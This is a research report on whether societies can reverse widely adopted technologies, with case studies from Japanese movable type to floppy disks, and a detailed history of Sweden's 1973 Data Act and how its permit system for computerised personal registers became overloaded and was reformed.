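# Can a widely adopted technology be reversed? Sweden's database permits and other historical cases

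## What counts as reversing a technology

Reversing a technology means causing a lasting fall in its use after it has become widespread, while its users would still rather keep it. Governments have tried this with weapons, fuels and chemicals, and occasionally with computer systems. Sweden made an early attempt to control a computer technology by law. From 1973 to 1998 it required official permission for computerised files about people, then dropped the requirement. Artificial intelligence (AI) has drawn new interest to such cases, because some people would like to slow it down or partly withdraw it, while others think it can no longer be withdrawn.

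People who have studied the history disagree sharply. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argues in his book *The Coming Wave* that humanity has essentially never said no to a technology of this kind. He looks mostly at general-purpose technologies, which spread across the whole economy and lead to further inventions, as printing and electricity did. The Ottoman Empire went without a printing press until 1727, Japan's shoguns shut out the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China refused British manufactures, but in the long run, Suleyman writes, "none of it worked". Harrison (2023) sets out this argument and rejects it in *Efficacy of AI Activism*.

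Harrison replies first that a technology that eventually arrives everywhere may still arrive decades or centuries late, and the delay may matter a great deal to the people who live through it. His second reply is that the forces behind technologies differ. Individual tinkerers developed electricity and the telephone, whereas a handful of very large companies build the leading AI models, so the history of electricity is poor evidence of how hard AI would be to restrain. Harrison adds that protest seems to have helped stop, among other things, experiments in cooling the Earth with reflective particles, Sweden's nuclear weapons programme and Germany's nuclear power stations. He spent only a few hours on each case, so they are leads more than findings. Clancy takes a middle position in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, arguing that policy can do a lot to change the timing, order and details of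 technologies, but that the major ones probably appear eventually in some form.

Most of this argument is about whether technologies arrive, rather than whether societies can give them up once they have. The Ottomans kept the press out for a long time, which is different from taking it away from a country full of printers. Clancy's claim, too, is about whether technologies appear. Someone who believes that every important technology will appear sooner or later could still think that a society can give some of them up afterwards. It is also consistent to be impressed by how many weapons nobody built and doubt that any government could get people to give up their phones.

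### Definitions and a test

Part of the disagreement is about words, so this report defines four terms. A *reversal* happens when a decision to give up a technology that is widespread and still useful to its users causes a lasting fall in its use. A *restriction* is a rule that limits who may use a technology, or for what, while its use continues. Driving licences, for example, restrict the use of cars without reversing it. *Replacement* happens when a technology disappears because users preferred something else, without any decision to stop it. *Non-development* covers technologies that people could have built or brought into general use but didn't.

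Scholars of technology draw similar distinctions, though their field has studied how new technologies emerge far more than how old ones disappear. Koretsky and Stegmaier, who call this an "innovation bias" in *Technologies in Decline*, place cases of decline on a scale from emergent, which nobody intends, to deliberate. *Killing the coal*, a study of how countries give up coal power, likewise separates the passive fading out of a technology from the active effort to phase it out. Replacement is a kind of fading out, while a phase-out is an attempt at reversal that may fail.

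A true reversal has to meet four conditions:

1. Use was wide.
2. The technology was still useful to the people who had it.
3. A decision caused the fall in use.
4. The fall lasted.

The first condition should be measured by the share of possible users who had the technology at its peak. The share is of possible users, not of all people, because a machine in every hospital is in wide use even if hardly anyone owns one. There is no natural threshold, but the condition is meant to ensure that stopping took away something many people were used to.

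Usefulness is the hardest of the four to measure because it depends on what people would have done without the decision. The best evidence is how they behave afterwards. If they stockpile the product, smuggle it, lobby for exemptions or go back to it as soon as the rule lapses, they still wanted it. If hardly anyone objects, people were probably already abandoning the technology.

A law deserves little credit for a decline in a technology's use if the decline began years before the law, or was just as fast in a neighbouring country without such a law. A seller's decision can count, just as a government's can, provided it binds people who would otherwise have kept using the technology.

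Measuring the share of users again five or ten years later shows whether the fall lasted. Ten is better, because a declining technology can recover. Koretsky and Stegmaier mention the revival of coal power and describe "zombie" technologies that strong interests push back into the market. A technology can count as reversed even if some use remains. The insecticide DDT is still used against disease-carrying insects, and a few special-purpose incandescent bulbs are still sold. It also matters what replaced the technology. A banned activity may move to another country, another product or a hidden form, which is called *displacement*, and the figures for the original product will then make the ban look more effective than it was.

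### Movable type, floppy disks and human cloning

Japan's printers seem to have reversed their adoption of movable type. From the 1590s they set pages from separate pieces of type that they could reuse for other books. Within about fifty years they had returned to the older method of carving a whole page, text and pictures together, into a block of wood. Kornicki's *Printing Technologies and Book Production in Seventeenth-Century Japan* traces the change through a catalogue of surviving books. Type dominated from 1600 to about 1625. Woodblock titles overtook it in 1624, and by the early 1650s type had almost disappeared, with five titles from 1650 to 1654 and none in the next four years.

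The same figures support different conclusions depending on what one counts. Because the book trade as a whole was growing, the number of titles in movable type kept rising until 1626, two years after type had lost its lead. The count then jumped to 146 titles in 1646, but this was not a revival, since 131 of them belong to a single edition of the Buddhist canon, a project of the monk Tenkai with the shogun's support.

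The Japanese scholar Ōuchida Sadao has suggested that printers deliberately gave up type for their own safety, because they had come to associate it with Christianity, which the government was suppressing at the time. If so, this would at least resemble a reversal. Kornicki thinks the theory is weak, and the dates support his view. The shogun's own household printed with type while Christians were already under pressure, the change was gradual, and a shogun would hardly have sponsored Tenkai's canon in the 1640s if type had been suspect.

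Commercial reasons are a better explanation than the number of Chinese characters, since there were at least 5,000 but Korean printers coped with them. A printer who used type had to either keep the pages set up, which tied up the type, or break them up and set the whole book again if demand returned. Carved blocks could be stored for as long as necessary, and in 1864 printers were still using a set from 1673. Kornicki adds a reason of his own. A widening public needed glosses, the small marks beside the text that show how to pronounce a character or how to read a Chinese sentence as Japanese, and these were easy to carve but awkward to set in type. Two popular medical handbooks were first printed in type, mostly without glosses, and then from woodblocks with them. Another historian, Takagi Takaaki, doubts that the technical difficulty was decisive, because some books in type did have glosses,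 though fewer than one in ten. He attributes their absence to the period and the kind of book.

Either way, no authority told the printers to stop. They switched to woodblocks because woodblocks served their customers better, so this was a replacement in which an older technology replaced a newer one. The case easily meets the first condition. It also meets the fourth, because type did not return, apart from small runs, until the Meiji period, which began in 1868. But it fails the third, so going back to an older tool is not enough to make a reversal.

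The floppy disk is a simpler case. In the 1990s people usually stored and carried personal files on 3.5-inch disks, according to techpartner.news' *Sony ends production of 3.5 inch floppy disk*. Starting with Apple's first iMac, computer makers dropped the drive in favour of rewritable CDs and later USB sticks. Sony's sales fell from 47 million disks in 2000 to 8.5 million in 2009, and the company announced that it would stop making them in March 2011, as ITPro's *Sony kills off the floppy disk* reported. Evertiq's *Floppy-Disk to die a peaceful death* (2010) gives 12 million for Japan alone in the last year, possibly because it counts every maker's disks. By either figure, the floppy had lost most of its market before Sony acted. Apple and Sony both decided to abandon it, but their decisions followed users or came slightly ahead of them, and better alternatives were available.

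Law affected the floppy disk's decline only at the end, and it slowed the decline. Japanese ministries still required businesses to submit forms on disks long after shops had lost interest in them. By June 2024, the country's digital agency had scrapped 1,034 regulations on the use of floppies, TechSpot reported, but one on vehicle recycling remained. Rules can therefore prolong a technology's use as well as shorten it, so a slow decline doesn't prove that ordinary users still find the technology useful.

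Human reproductive cloning is the favourite example of people who think societies can refuse a technology. News of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, broke in February 1997, and scientists have been able to clone human embryos since about 2013. Yet Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, knew of no one who had made a cloned baby or apparently even tried. He was most surprised that nobody had announced a plan to make one. In July 2026 the longevity enthusiast Bryan Johnson said that he had cloned himself, but he had only a dish of stem cells made by reprogramming adult cells, as Landymore (2026) explained in *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*.

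Laws only partly explain the absence of human cloning. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* counts about 46 countries with a formal ban, less than a quarter of the world's total, and Greely notes that the laws hardly changed in the two decades before he wrote. Over that time, other sources of stem cells made cloned embryos less valuable to researchers. The procedure is also dangerous. Robert Lanza, whose company cloned human embryos in 2001, told Scientific American that some 25 per cent of cloned animals have overt problems, and he compared an attempt on a human to launching a baby in a rocket with a 50 per cent chance of exploding. Revulsion, law, risk and low demand all discouraged human cloning, and it is hard to say which mattered most. Whatever the cause, cloning never had users, so it fails the first condition and belongs under non-development.

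### The lists of restraint

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studied AI governance at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, has gathered the largest collection of cases. It contains about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, held back from or abandoned after development. Maas stresses that many need much more analysis. He also rates how strong the restraint was and how well each case carries over to advanced AI, and he describes these ratings as subjective.

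Maas's published examples, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), are mostly technologies that never reached the public. They include a 10-gigaton bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. Only two seem to have had many users beforehand. One is the electric car, which in the 1900s had as large a share of the American market as the petrol car. The other is the gun in Japan, which Maas reports was banned for some 250 years under the Tokugawa shoguns. The Japanese case might conceivably meet all four conditions, but the essay doesn't say how many guns were in use before and after the ban, so one can't tell whether it was a reversal or a restriction.

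A second collection comes from the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI. The project looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and then investigate the promising ones. Because the definition depends on motive, a technology can qualify however many people use it, even if no one does.

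By 2023, AI Impacts' list *Incentivized technologies not pursued* had three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Of these, only nuclear power was in wide use anywhere. The list also had eleven plausible cases that the group had not yet examined. A few, such as the refrigerant gases called CFCs, had been widely used. Others, such as nanotechnology, the genetic engineering of humans, and the use of nuclear explosions in construction, had few users or none.

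One objection to both collections is that many of the technologies were too expensive or not good enough. Maas attributes the electric car's decline to buyers thinking petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring. But early batteries were poor, and a car that can't go far will lose to one that can, whatever buyers think of its image. Verfassungsblog's essay concedes part of the point. In some cases the people in charge did think the technology unworkable, too costly or redundant, and in others they disagreed among themselves. Maas finds real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only "a few". AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* treats a related problem as the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. Society as a whole would have gained from more nuclear power or faster vaccine trials, but it is unclear how much of the gain any one company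 could have kept. If companies could have kept little of it, they had little incentive to pursue these technologies in the first place.

Still, when restraint itself made a technology expensive or unproven, the expense isn't evidence against restraint as the explanation. Nuclear plants at first became cheaper in the normal way, with costs falling by a roughly constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. According to AI Impacts, regulation and public opposition from about 1970 raised the price of each plant and also reduced the number built, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. A later observer sees only that the technology is uncompetitive. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering point to the lack of evidence that it is safe, but the evidence is lacking partly because they have blocked the experiments.

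Maas argues that the historical record makes restraint look rarer than it was. People remember the weapons that states built despite treaties, but a weapon that was designed and never built gets a footnote at best, and later readers tend to assume it would never have worked. Successful bans are overlooked because, once a product is gone and people have stopped missing it, its removal no longer looks like a decision about technology. Leaded petrol is now discussed as part of public health, and CFCs as part of protecting the ozone layer, so someone who asks whether a society has ever taken back a technology may not think of either.

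The lists are biased in the opposite direction. A researcher who asks colleagues for examples of restraint will hear about bans that held and projects that stopped, but not about the dozens of rules that users ignored until the authorities quietly repealed them. Even 160 sound cases of restraint would not give a success rate, because the number of failed attempts is missing. Lists of protests have a different problem, which is that they record attempts, and an attempt may not reduce the use of a technology. Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI* describes one such list, the AI Resist List, a public database that appeared in 2026 and collects lawsuits, labour organising, local campaigns and art directed against the AI industry.

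One way to avoid the problem is to choose a rule without regard to its outcome, then track the technology's use for as long as the rule was in force. Sweden's permit law suits this approach better than most. It covered a whole class of computer files when computers were still rare, and it remained law after computers had become ordinary office equipment.

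## How Sweden's Data Act of 1973 put personal databases under permit

The Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, passed the Data Act on 12 April 1973. The act required anyone who wanted to keep a computerised file about people to get permission from a new authority, the Data Inspection Board. No other country had a national law of this kind, though the West German state of Hesse had passed a data protection act on 7 October 1970. Hesse's government had begun collecting data on a large scale to help it plan economic and social policy. Critics feared that this would strengthen the executive against the legislature and cost citizens their privacy, according to *National Data Protection Laws before 1980* (2019). Unlike Hesse's act, which covered only the state's own records, the Swedish act also applied to companies, associations and private individuals.

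### Why Sweden went first

Swedish authorities put their records on computers early. According to *When Computers Became Dangerous* (Ilshammar, 2007), computers in the 1950s were mainly calculating machines for the armed forces and engineers. During the 1960s, the tax and social security administrations led the way in using them for office work, because the growing welfare state had more people and payments to track. From 1966, the judicial administration, debt enforcement service and labour market administration also got large systems.

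Sweden's personal identity number helped make these records unusually easy to exploit. Every register used it to identify people, so an authority could match one register with another very easily. Wijkman points out in *Vad skall Storebror få veta?* ("What should Big Brother be allowed to know?") that the authorities had already held most of the same information on paper. The labour of putting it together had protected people's privacy, and the computer removed that protection. Wijkman was a member of parliament for the conservative Moderate Party and opposed large state registers, but this argument doesn't depend on his politics.

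The other feature was public access to official documents. Anyone in Sweden may read them unless a secrecy rule prevents it, and the courts had extended this right to computer records and even to copies of whole registers. A Danish government committee studied the Swedish system before proposing a law for Denmark. Its report, Registerudvalget's *Delbetænkning om offentlige registre* (1976), explains that Swedish companies had used the right of access to build registers of the entire population for purposes such as advertising and credit checks. Authorities, above all Statistics Sweden, also sold personal data.

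One such sale brought the problem to parliament in 1967. A company had microfilmed people's applications to a local housing authority, put the information on a computer and offered it for sale. Kurt Hugosson, a Social Democrat who had run Gothenburg's statistics office, asked the minister of justice to make such information secret. In January 1969 he and his party colleague Kaj Björk proposed a wider inquiry into computers and privacy, and in April the government appointed a committee on public access and secrecy. The work that led to the Data Act therefore began well before the public uproar usually credited with prompting it.

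The uproar came in October 1970, when people had to return their forms for the population and housing census. The reaction surprised officials because the questions differed little from those of 1960 and 1965. Critics objected that landlords and caretakers collected the forms and could read them, and that Statistics Sweden sold data. They also objected that authorities could combine harmless details from several registers into a revealing picture of a person. Some newspapers wrote of a state like the one in Orwell's *1984*. According to Wijkman, thousands refused to fill in the form.

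It is hard to tell how many people shared this anger. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against authorities, ruled on 23 complaints about the census. But when Statistics Sweden surveyed the public later that autumn, 71 per cent thought the census had been useful to society and only 13 per cent had felt uneasy about giving some of the details, though 35 per cent saw a risk that the data would leak. People may have answered more favourably because Statistics Sweden was asking about its own conduct, but probably not by enough to hide an angry majority. Ilshammar leaves open whether the newspapers reflected public concern or created it.

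Politicians reacted strongly. As soon as the newly elected Riksdag met in October, members from every party except the governing Social Democrats put a total of nine formal questions to the government about computers and privacy. From 1960 to 1973, Ilshammar counts 96 parliamentary initiatives on privacy from the three non-socialist parties and 37 from the Social Democrats and the Communists. The difference exaggerates how far the right led on computers. Some of the initiatives attacked the collective enrolment of people in the Social Democratic Party, which has nothing to do with databases, and until 1971 members often introduced the same motion in both chambers. A governing party also has less need for motions, because its ministers can write bills.

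The non-socialist parties worried mostly about the state's registers, while the Communists worried about private ones and feared that credit records might fall into foreign hands. In the spring of 1972 they together blocked funding for a central population register until there was a law to protect privacy. This gave the government a practical reason to want such a law, since it could not go ahead with its computers without one. The Data Act was therefore, at least in part, a way to let the registers grow. In Ilshammar's account, resistance to computerisation could not be overcome without bringing the registers under public control.

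Some people in the debate had wanted to ban computerised registers or identity numbers altogether, but in June 1972 the committee proposed permits instead. Its members agreed with one another and bargained mostly with the expert from Statistics Sweden, which depended on personal data. Private companies took little interest, even though they would soon submit most of the applications. The government's bill of February 1973 followed the committee's proposal closely. Members of all parties supported it but called it a first step that parliament would have to revise.

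### The permit rule and the test

Sources disagree about when the act came into force because it did so in two stages. The act, whose original text Registerudvalget reprints, is dated 11 May 1973 and took effect on 1 July that year. But the permit requirement and the rules on conditions, corrections and access applied only from 1 July 1974. The inspection powers took effect in the first stage, so for a year the Board could enter computer rooms and demand information about registers that did not yet need its permission. The Board opened on 1 July 1973, according to Utredningen om Datainspektionens framtida verksamhetsinriktning (2002), a later government inquiry into its work.

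Owners of registers that were already running when the second stage began had to apply for a permit before 1 January 1975. They could then keep running the registers without one until the Board reached a final decision, but had to notify the Board before adding new kinds of data or new purposes.

The act defined a *personal register* as any register, list or other set of notes kept by automatic data processing and containing information that could be traced to the individual it concerned. It set no minimum size and covered trivial information as well as sensitive, so a list of a dozen names and telephone numbers qualified if it was on a computer. Even a register for purely private use needed a permit until 1982, when parliament exempted such registers and introduced simpler licences for many others. The act did not cover card indexes, however sensitive their contents. The Danish committee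 saw that some paper files could do as much harm as electronic ones, but thought it safest for a legislator to begin with computers and extend the rules later if necessary.

Whoever controlled a register and kept it for their own activities had to apply for the permit, so a company could not avoid the law by hiring someone else to run the computer. The rule also affected the trade in public records. An advertiser might still have a right to see an official list, but needed their own permit before turning the names into a computerised register.

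The Board had to grant a permit if it had no reason to assume that the register would, if the applicant followed the Board's conditions, unduly intrude on the privacy of the people in it. It had to consider especially the kind and amount of information and what those people thought, or could be assumed to think, of the register. It could estimate their views without holding a survey.

The act did not define "undue", the key word in its test. The test also did not list a register's usefulness as something to consider, whereas a Norwegian draft law of 1975 would have required the authorities to weigh a register's benefits against its drawbacks. In Sweden, even a pointless register was entitled to a permit if it did no harm, and one that intruded unduly was not, however useful it was. In practice, though, it must have been difficult to decide how much intrusion was undue without asking what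 the register was for.

Some information required stronger reasons, as this table sets out.

| Information in the register | Who could get a permit under the 1973 text |
|---|---|
| Suspected crimes, convictions, punishments, and compulsory measures such as psychiatric detention | An authority with a legal duty to record it; anyone else only for exceptionally strong reasons |
| Other information about illness or health, social assistance, or care for alcohol abuse | An authority with a legal duty to record it; anyone else only for special reasons |
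| Political or religious views | Anyone, authorities included, only for special reasons; associations could register their own members under the ordinary test |

The version of the act most easily found in English, the Data Inspection Board of Sweden's *The Data Act 1973* (1996), can mislead readers about the original rules because it includes amendments up to 1989. Its rules for sensitive data also cover race and sexual life, neither of which was mentioned in the original text.

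With each permit, the Board had to state the purpose of the register and which information it could contain. It could limit the permit to a certain period if there were special reasons. It also had to set any other conditions needed to prevent undue intrusion. These could cover how the owner collected the information, what equipment he used, what he did with the data, whether he told the people concerned, whom he gave the data to, when he deleted them and how he kept them secure. The Board could not use its conditions to reduce the public's constitutional right to see official documents, so the tension between privacy and open government that had started the debate remained.

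The owner of a register needed separate approval from the Board to release information if there was reason to think that someone would process it by computer in another country. Without this rule, a company could have escaped the act by moving its register abroad, which would have been displacement in the sense used earlier. By the time of the Danish report, about 60 Swedish companies already had data processed abroad, much of it in Denmark and Norway.

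The act also gave rights to the people in the registers. Once every twelve months, they could ask what a register contained about them and get a free answer, unless a secrecy rule forbade it. The register's owner had to investigate information that might be wrong and correct or remove it where there was reason to. If wrong information caused damage, the owner had to pay compensation, which could cover suffering as well as financial loss. Some owners found it expensive to answer so many requests. In the first year, Statistics Sweden received about 30,000 and spent an extra 4 million kronor on wages to answer them. It complained that people had no real interest in checking every detail of records used only for statistics.

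### Inspections, penalties and the state's exemption

The Board's inspectors could enter any premises where someone processed data by computer, read the documents and have the computer run for them. They made 272 visits in the first year, none of which led to a formal reprimand or special conditions. If a register intruded unduly on people's privacy, the Board could tighten the permit's conditions, or withdraw the permit if nothing else would protect people.

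Anyone who kept a register without a permit or broke the Board's conditions, even through carelessness, could be fined or imprisoned for up to a year. The state could also confiscate a register that had no permit, unless this was obviously unreasonable. For a business, losing its customer file might well have been worse than the fine. A separate offence, data trespass, carried up to two years in prison for breaking into computer records or unlawfully altering them.

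Applicants could appeal the Board's decisions to the government. The Chancellor of Justice, the government's chief legal officer, could appeal on behalf of the public, and so could in principle challenge a permit that the Board had granted too easily.

The largest gap in the system was that a register needed no permit if the government or the Riksdag had decided to create it. They had to ask for the Board's opinion first, but they didn't have to follow it. The Board could set conditions for such a register only on matters they had not already settled, and it could not overrule them later.

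An ordinary authority or a municipality that set up a register on its own initiative had to apply for a permit like anyone else, so Wijkman's claim that public registers in general needed only notification is too broad. Public authorities had sent the Board 568 cases by the end of June 1975, and only 153 of them were notifications of registers that the government or parliament had decided on.

The number of exempt registers is a poor measure of their importance, though, because a single one could cover the whole country. Wijkman's example is a national tax register, which the Riksdag approved against the votes of the Moderates and the Centre Party. It then emerged that the tax authority had approached insurance companies about matching their customer lists with its own data. The computer could pick out people who declared low incomes but paid high premiums. This would no doubt have caught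 tax evaders, but it was also the kind of matching that had alarmed people in 1970, and it would have used a register that needed no permit.

One can defend the exemption on democratic grounds, since an elected parliament is a better judge of a national tax register than a board of officials. Four of the ten members of the Board's governing body came from the Riksdag. But the argument is weaker for registers the government created without a vote in parliament. The non-socialist parties had feared the state's registers more than any others.

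### A sick-leave register, from application to decision

Suppose a manufacturer with 600 employees already paid wages by computer and in 1975 wanted to record sick leave too, including the dates of each absence and the diagnosis on the doctor's certificate. The steps in this invented example follow the 1973 act and the Board's procedure at the time.

The firm would need a permit if its personnel office kept the notes on a computer, which made them a personal register, but not if it kept them on cards. It would have to apply before it began, using a form that gave the firm's name and the register's name and purpose. Eleven annexes had to explain where the information came from, how the computer processed it, who would receive it and what equipment the firm used. They also covered how employees could see their records and have mistakes corrected, when the firm would delete old data, and how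 it would protect the register or reconstruct it after a loss.

Owners of common types of register, including payroll and personnel registers, could apply on a simpler form, which the Board stamped to grant the permit. They could do this only if the register was limited to certain kinds of information and they accepted standard terms for storing and disclosing it. Names, job titles and wages presumably qualified, but diagnoses almost certainly did not, because the act treated information about illness as sensitive.

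In the full procedure, the firm then had to show special reasons for keeping a register of illnesses, since a private employer had no legal duty to keep one. It might say that it needed the dates to calculate pay and plan shifts, which would be a fair reason for recording that an employee was away but a poor one for recording that she had been treated for depression. The Board would also consider whether the register would intrude unduly on employees' privacy. It had to take their attitude into account, including any objection that managers could use the diagnoses to decide whom to dismiss.

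The Board would probably permit a smaller register than the firm had asked for. It could limit the purpose to pay and staffing, allow dates but not diagnoses, restrict access to the payroll office and require the firm to delete each entry after, say, two years. It could also make the firm tell its employees about the register. If the firm still wanted to record diagnoses, it could appeal to the government. It would also need the Board's consent to have the data processed on a computer in Denmark.

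Once the register was running, an employee could ask to see her own entries once a year. Adding diagnoses anyway would be a crime, and the Board could respond by tightening the conditions or, as a last resort, withdrawing the permit. If the firm still carried on, the state could confiscate the register.

Much in this example depends on the Board's judgement, because the act contained no detailed rules for employers. It still had none when Datalagsutredningen's *Personregistrering inom arbetslivs-, forsknings- och massmedieområdena, m.m* (1991), an official review of the act, suggested considering explicit rules on employees' health data. A permit system can work under a vague law because officials decide each case before any harm is done, but they have to read every application.

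The Danish committee rejected permits for public registers in its own country partly because it considered them the most cumbersome form of control and the one that required the most staff. The alternative was to let owners notify the authority and begin, which meant that a harmful register might run for a while before anyone examined it. Whether this was acceptable depended on how much damage a register could do in the meantime, and the committee unanimously thought that notification was enough. The Swedish Board admitted that notification would also have been enough for about 90 per cent of its registers, but it preferred permits because with them it knew more about what was going on.

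### Who used computers in 1973

Computers were still rare when the act passed, though exact figures are hard to find. Ilshammar counts about 130 machines in 1963, apparently in the whole country, with roughly a quarter of them in public administration. His wording could also mean 130 in public administration alone, which would put the total at around 500. The number had certainly grown by 1973, but computers were still machines for organisations.

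The number of registers gives a better idea of how far the regulated activity had spread. In its 1973 bill, the government estimated that Sweden had about 4,000 computerised registers of people. By the end of June 1975, the Board had received some 14,600 cases. About 840 of these were new applications from the first half of 1975, after the deadline for existing registers, and the cases may not correspond exactly to the registers in the estimate. Even so, the government had evidently decided to examine every register while greatly underestimating how many there were.

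About 96 per cent of the cases came from outside the public authorities. The debate had been mostly about the state, but the typical applicant was a business with a list of its staff or customers. The more sensitive registers were mainly in the public sector, where authorities handled information about crime, health and social assistance. Neither figure shows what share of Swedish businesses kept personal registers, so it is uncertain whether the registers were used widely enough to meet the first condition for a reversal. But they were clearly useful to their owners and already an ordinary part of running a large organisation.

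Hardly any private individuals can have kept a register on a computer in 1973, though almost all of them were listed in several. The act therefore protected mostly people it did not restrict, which made it much easier to pass than a law that took something away from voters.

The act required a firm to get a permit only if it wanted to keep information about people on a computer. It could buy a computer and use it to design bridges or count spare parts without a permit. Even the critics mostly wanted computers. The Liberals, who had made privacy one of their main causes, called in their 1972 party programme for using the positive possibilities of computing and for a data act to protect the individual. Helén (1973) quoted the programme in *i anledning av Kungl. Maj:ts proposition 1973:155 med förslag till kreditupplysningslag*, a motion on credit reporting, and spoke of the technology's undeniable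 advantages.

The Data Act was therefore designed to restrict personal databases rather than reverse their adoption. It let existing registers continue, obliged the Board to approve harmless new ones and left decisions about the largest state registers to the politicians who wanted them. In its bill, the government forecast that the number of registers would grow by about 500 a year.

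## What happened to the permits as computers spread, 1974–1994

The Data Inspection Board had too many applications almost from the start. The government had forecast about 500 new registers a year, but in the first half of 1975 new applications arrived at more than three times that rate, on top of the thousands of older registers that also needed a decision. According to SOU (2002), the government inquiry that later reviewed the Board's work, this happened partly because computers developed so quickly in the 1970s and partly because of how parliament had written the act. Nearly every computerised register needed a permit, however harmless it was, and its owner had to apply again before changing or extending it, so the Board kept having to review registers it had already approved.

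The Board used its simplified form from the beginning to keep the work manageable. It had no formal power to issue general rules and could only attach conditions to a particular permit. It therefore wrote standard rules for each common type of register and granted permits that referred to those rules when applicants sent in the simplified form. The Board did not really examine these applications. Datalagskommittén's *Integritet • Offentlighet • Informationsteknik* (1997), the report of a committee that drafted a new law, points out that the Board was in practice issuing general rules for whole fields of activity.

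For many registers, case-by-case approval was a formality. It still had some value, because the Board learned from the form who kept a register, and the owner received written rules. But officials had to open, check, stamp and file every form, which left them less time for the registers that needed thought.

Permit work also took staff away from inspections, since an applicant kept waiting will complain, whereas hardly anyone notices a missed inspection. As a result, the Board mostly judged registers by what their owners said they intended to do. Only a visit could show whether a firm had deleted its old data or kept diagnoses out of the payroll file.

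Norway, whose law on personal registers also required permits, had similar trouble. When the law had been in force for three years, *Utredning om endringer i personregisterloven* (Føyen 1983) described an increasingly clear mismatch between the law's aims and the staff available to carry them out. The Swedish problem was therefore probably not due only to one badly organised office.

Swedish politicians soon saw that the act needed changes. Erika von Brunken mentions several bills in parliament and a government commission, DALK, which in May 1976 began a general review of the law and the Board's experience. The basic rule that every register needed a permit still survived the 1970s, with one small exception. On 1 July 1979, three years before it exempted private registers in general, parliament exempted registers on certain kinds of equipment, such as home computers, if they obviously posed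 no threat to anyone's privacy.

Jan Freese, the head of the Board, seems to have recognized how little control anyone had over computers. In *Fastighetsdata*, an article from the late 1970s about a national property register, he predicted that the next generation would smile at the people who had imagined they were masters of the new technology.

### Why a fixed staff falls behind

Simple arithmetic explains much of the Board's difficulty. Suppose that an authority can decide 1,000 cases a year and receives exactly 1,000 in its first year. These numbers are invented and only illustrate the mechanism. If applications then grow by a fraction *g* every year while the staff stays the same, the number of undecided cases after *n* years is

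1,000 × [((1 + *g*)^*n* − 1) / *g* − *n*].

The table gives the result for two growth rates. The higher, 24 per cent, is roughly how fast the number of Swedish licence holders grew in the 1980s. Permit applications may well have grown more slowly.

| Yearly growth in applications | Undecided cases after 5 years | Undecided cases after 10 years | Time the staff can give each case in year 10 if they let no backlog build up |
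|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | about 1,100 | about 5,900 | 42 per cent of what it was in year 1 |
| 24 per cent | about 3,000 | about 21,600 | 14 per cent of what it was in year 1 |

If applications grew by only 10 per cent a year, someone who applied at the end of the tenth year would wait almost six years for an answer. Few governments would accept that wait, so the authority has to spend less time on each case or move staff from other work, and the Swedish Board did both.

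Moving staff from other work to permits helps only for a while. If permits occupy half the staff at first, they occupy everyone after about seven years when applications grow 10 per cent a year, or after a little more than three years when they grow 24 per cent a year. Doubling the staff at the outset gives the authority the same amount of time before applications again exceed what it can decide.

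The permits did not have to fail in the way they did. Parliament could have let the Board grow as fast as the number of applications and charged register owners for the cost. But computers were making it cheaper every year to set up a register, while an official needed as long as ever to read an application properly. The cost of the system would have kept rising with the number of computers, and most of the extra money would have been spent on examining registers that, by the Board's own estimate, needed only notification.

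### Permits for some registers, licences for the rest

In August 1981 DALK proposed to keep the permit requirement only for especially sensitive registers. Owners of other registers would just notify the Board, which would issue a licence. DALK expected the number of applications to rise further over the next few years, and it wanted the Board to concentrate on the registers that mattered and do more inspections. The new rules came into force on 1 July 1982.

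From then on, anyone who kept a computerised personal register needed a licence unless the register was purely private. One licence covered any number of registers for an annual fee. Some registers also needed a permit. According to Datalagsutredningen's review of the act, these included registers of illnesses, convictions, sexuality, race, or political and religious views, and registers that contained judgements about people. An owner also needed a permit to register people with whom he had no natural connection. A firm has such a connection with its employees and customers, but not with strangers whose names it has bought for an advertising campaign.

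The rules may have affected particular registers, but they did not keep down the number of organisations that used them. The number of licences rose from 8,500 in 1983 to just over 38,500 in 1990, or about 24 per cent a year. Part of the early increase may have come from organisations that had kept registers for years before notifying the Board. But the figures leave out much of the growth, because each licence covered any number of registers and the Board removed organisations that closed or merged. They also leave out anyone who never notified the Board.

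The reform was meant to reduce permit cases and leave more time for inspections. Instead, permit cases kept rising and inspections fell. According to SOU, the main reason was that society was using more and more computers. It was also hard to separate sensitive registers from harmless ones, because many applications covered both. The Board therefore still spent much of its time on information that didn't need such a thorough procedure.

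The Board later described another weakness of the reform. Most of the cases it no longer had to decide had been quick to handle, and other cases soon made up for them. In an invented example, 90 of every 100 applications are short forms that take 20 minutes each, or 30 hours in all, and the other ten take eight hours each, or 80 hours in all. Abolishing the short forms removes 90 per cent of the applications but only 27 per cent of the work. If the remaining applications then grow by 10 per cent a year, the staff are as busy as before after a little more than three years. At 24 per cent, it takes about a year and a half.

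### The Board argues against its own permits

In November 1988 the Board asked the ministry of justice to change the act without waiting for a complete review. Permit applications were taking up a considerable part of the Board's capacity. Most concerned situations it had already decided how to handle, so it learned little from new ones. The Board argued that in such cases there were often better ways to protect people than requiring a permit.

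The Board mainly favored advice and general rules. It believed that many register owners wanted to avoid intruding on people's privacy but needed to know how. It thought that answering their questions did more for privacy than the permits that took up its staff's time. It also wanted industry representatives to help write standards for their own fields, so that knowledge of privacy protection would spread.

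This part of the argument depends on the goodwill of register owners, and good advice won't stop an owner who means to misuse data. But the Board also made its proposal conditional on clearer and stricter duties in the act itself, with penalties for anyone who broke them. Many of an owner's duties had come from the conditions of his own permit, so without permits the law would have to spell them out.

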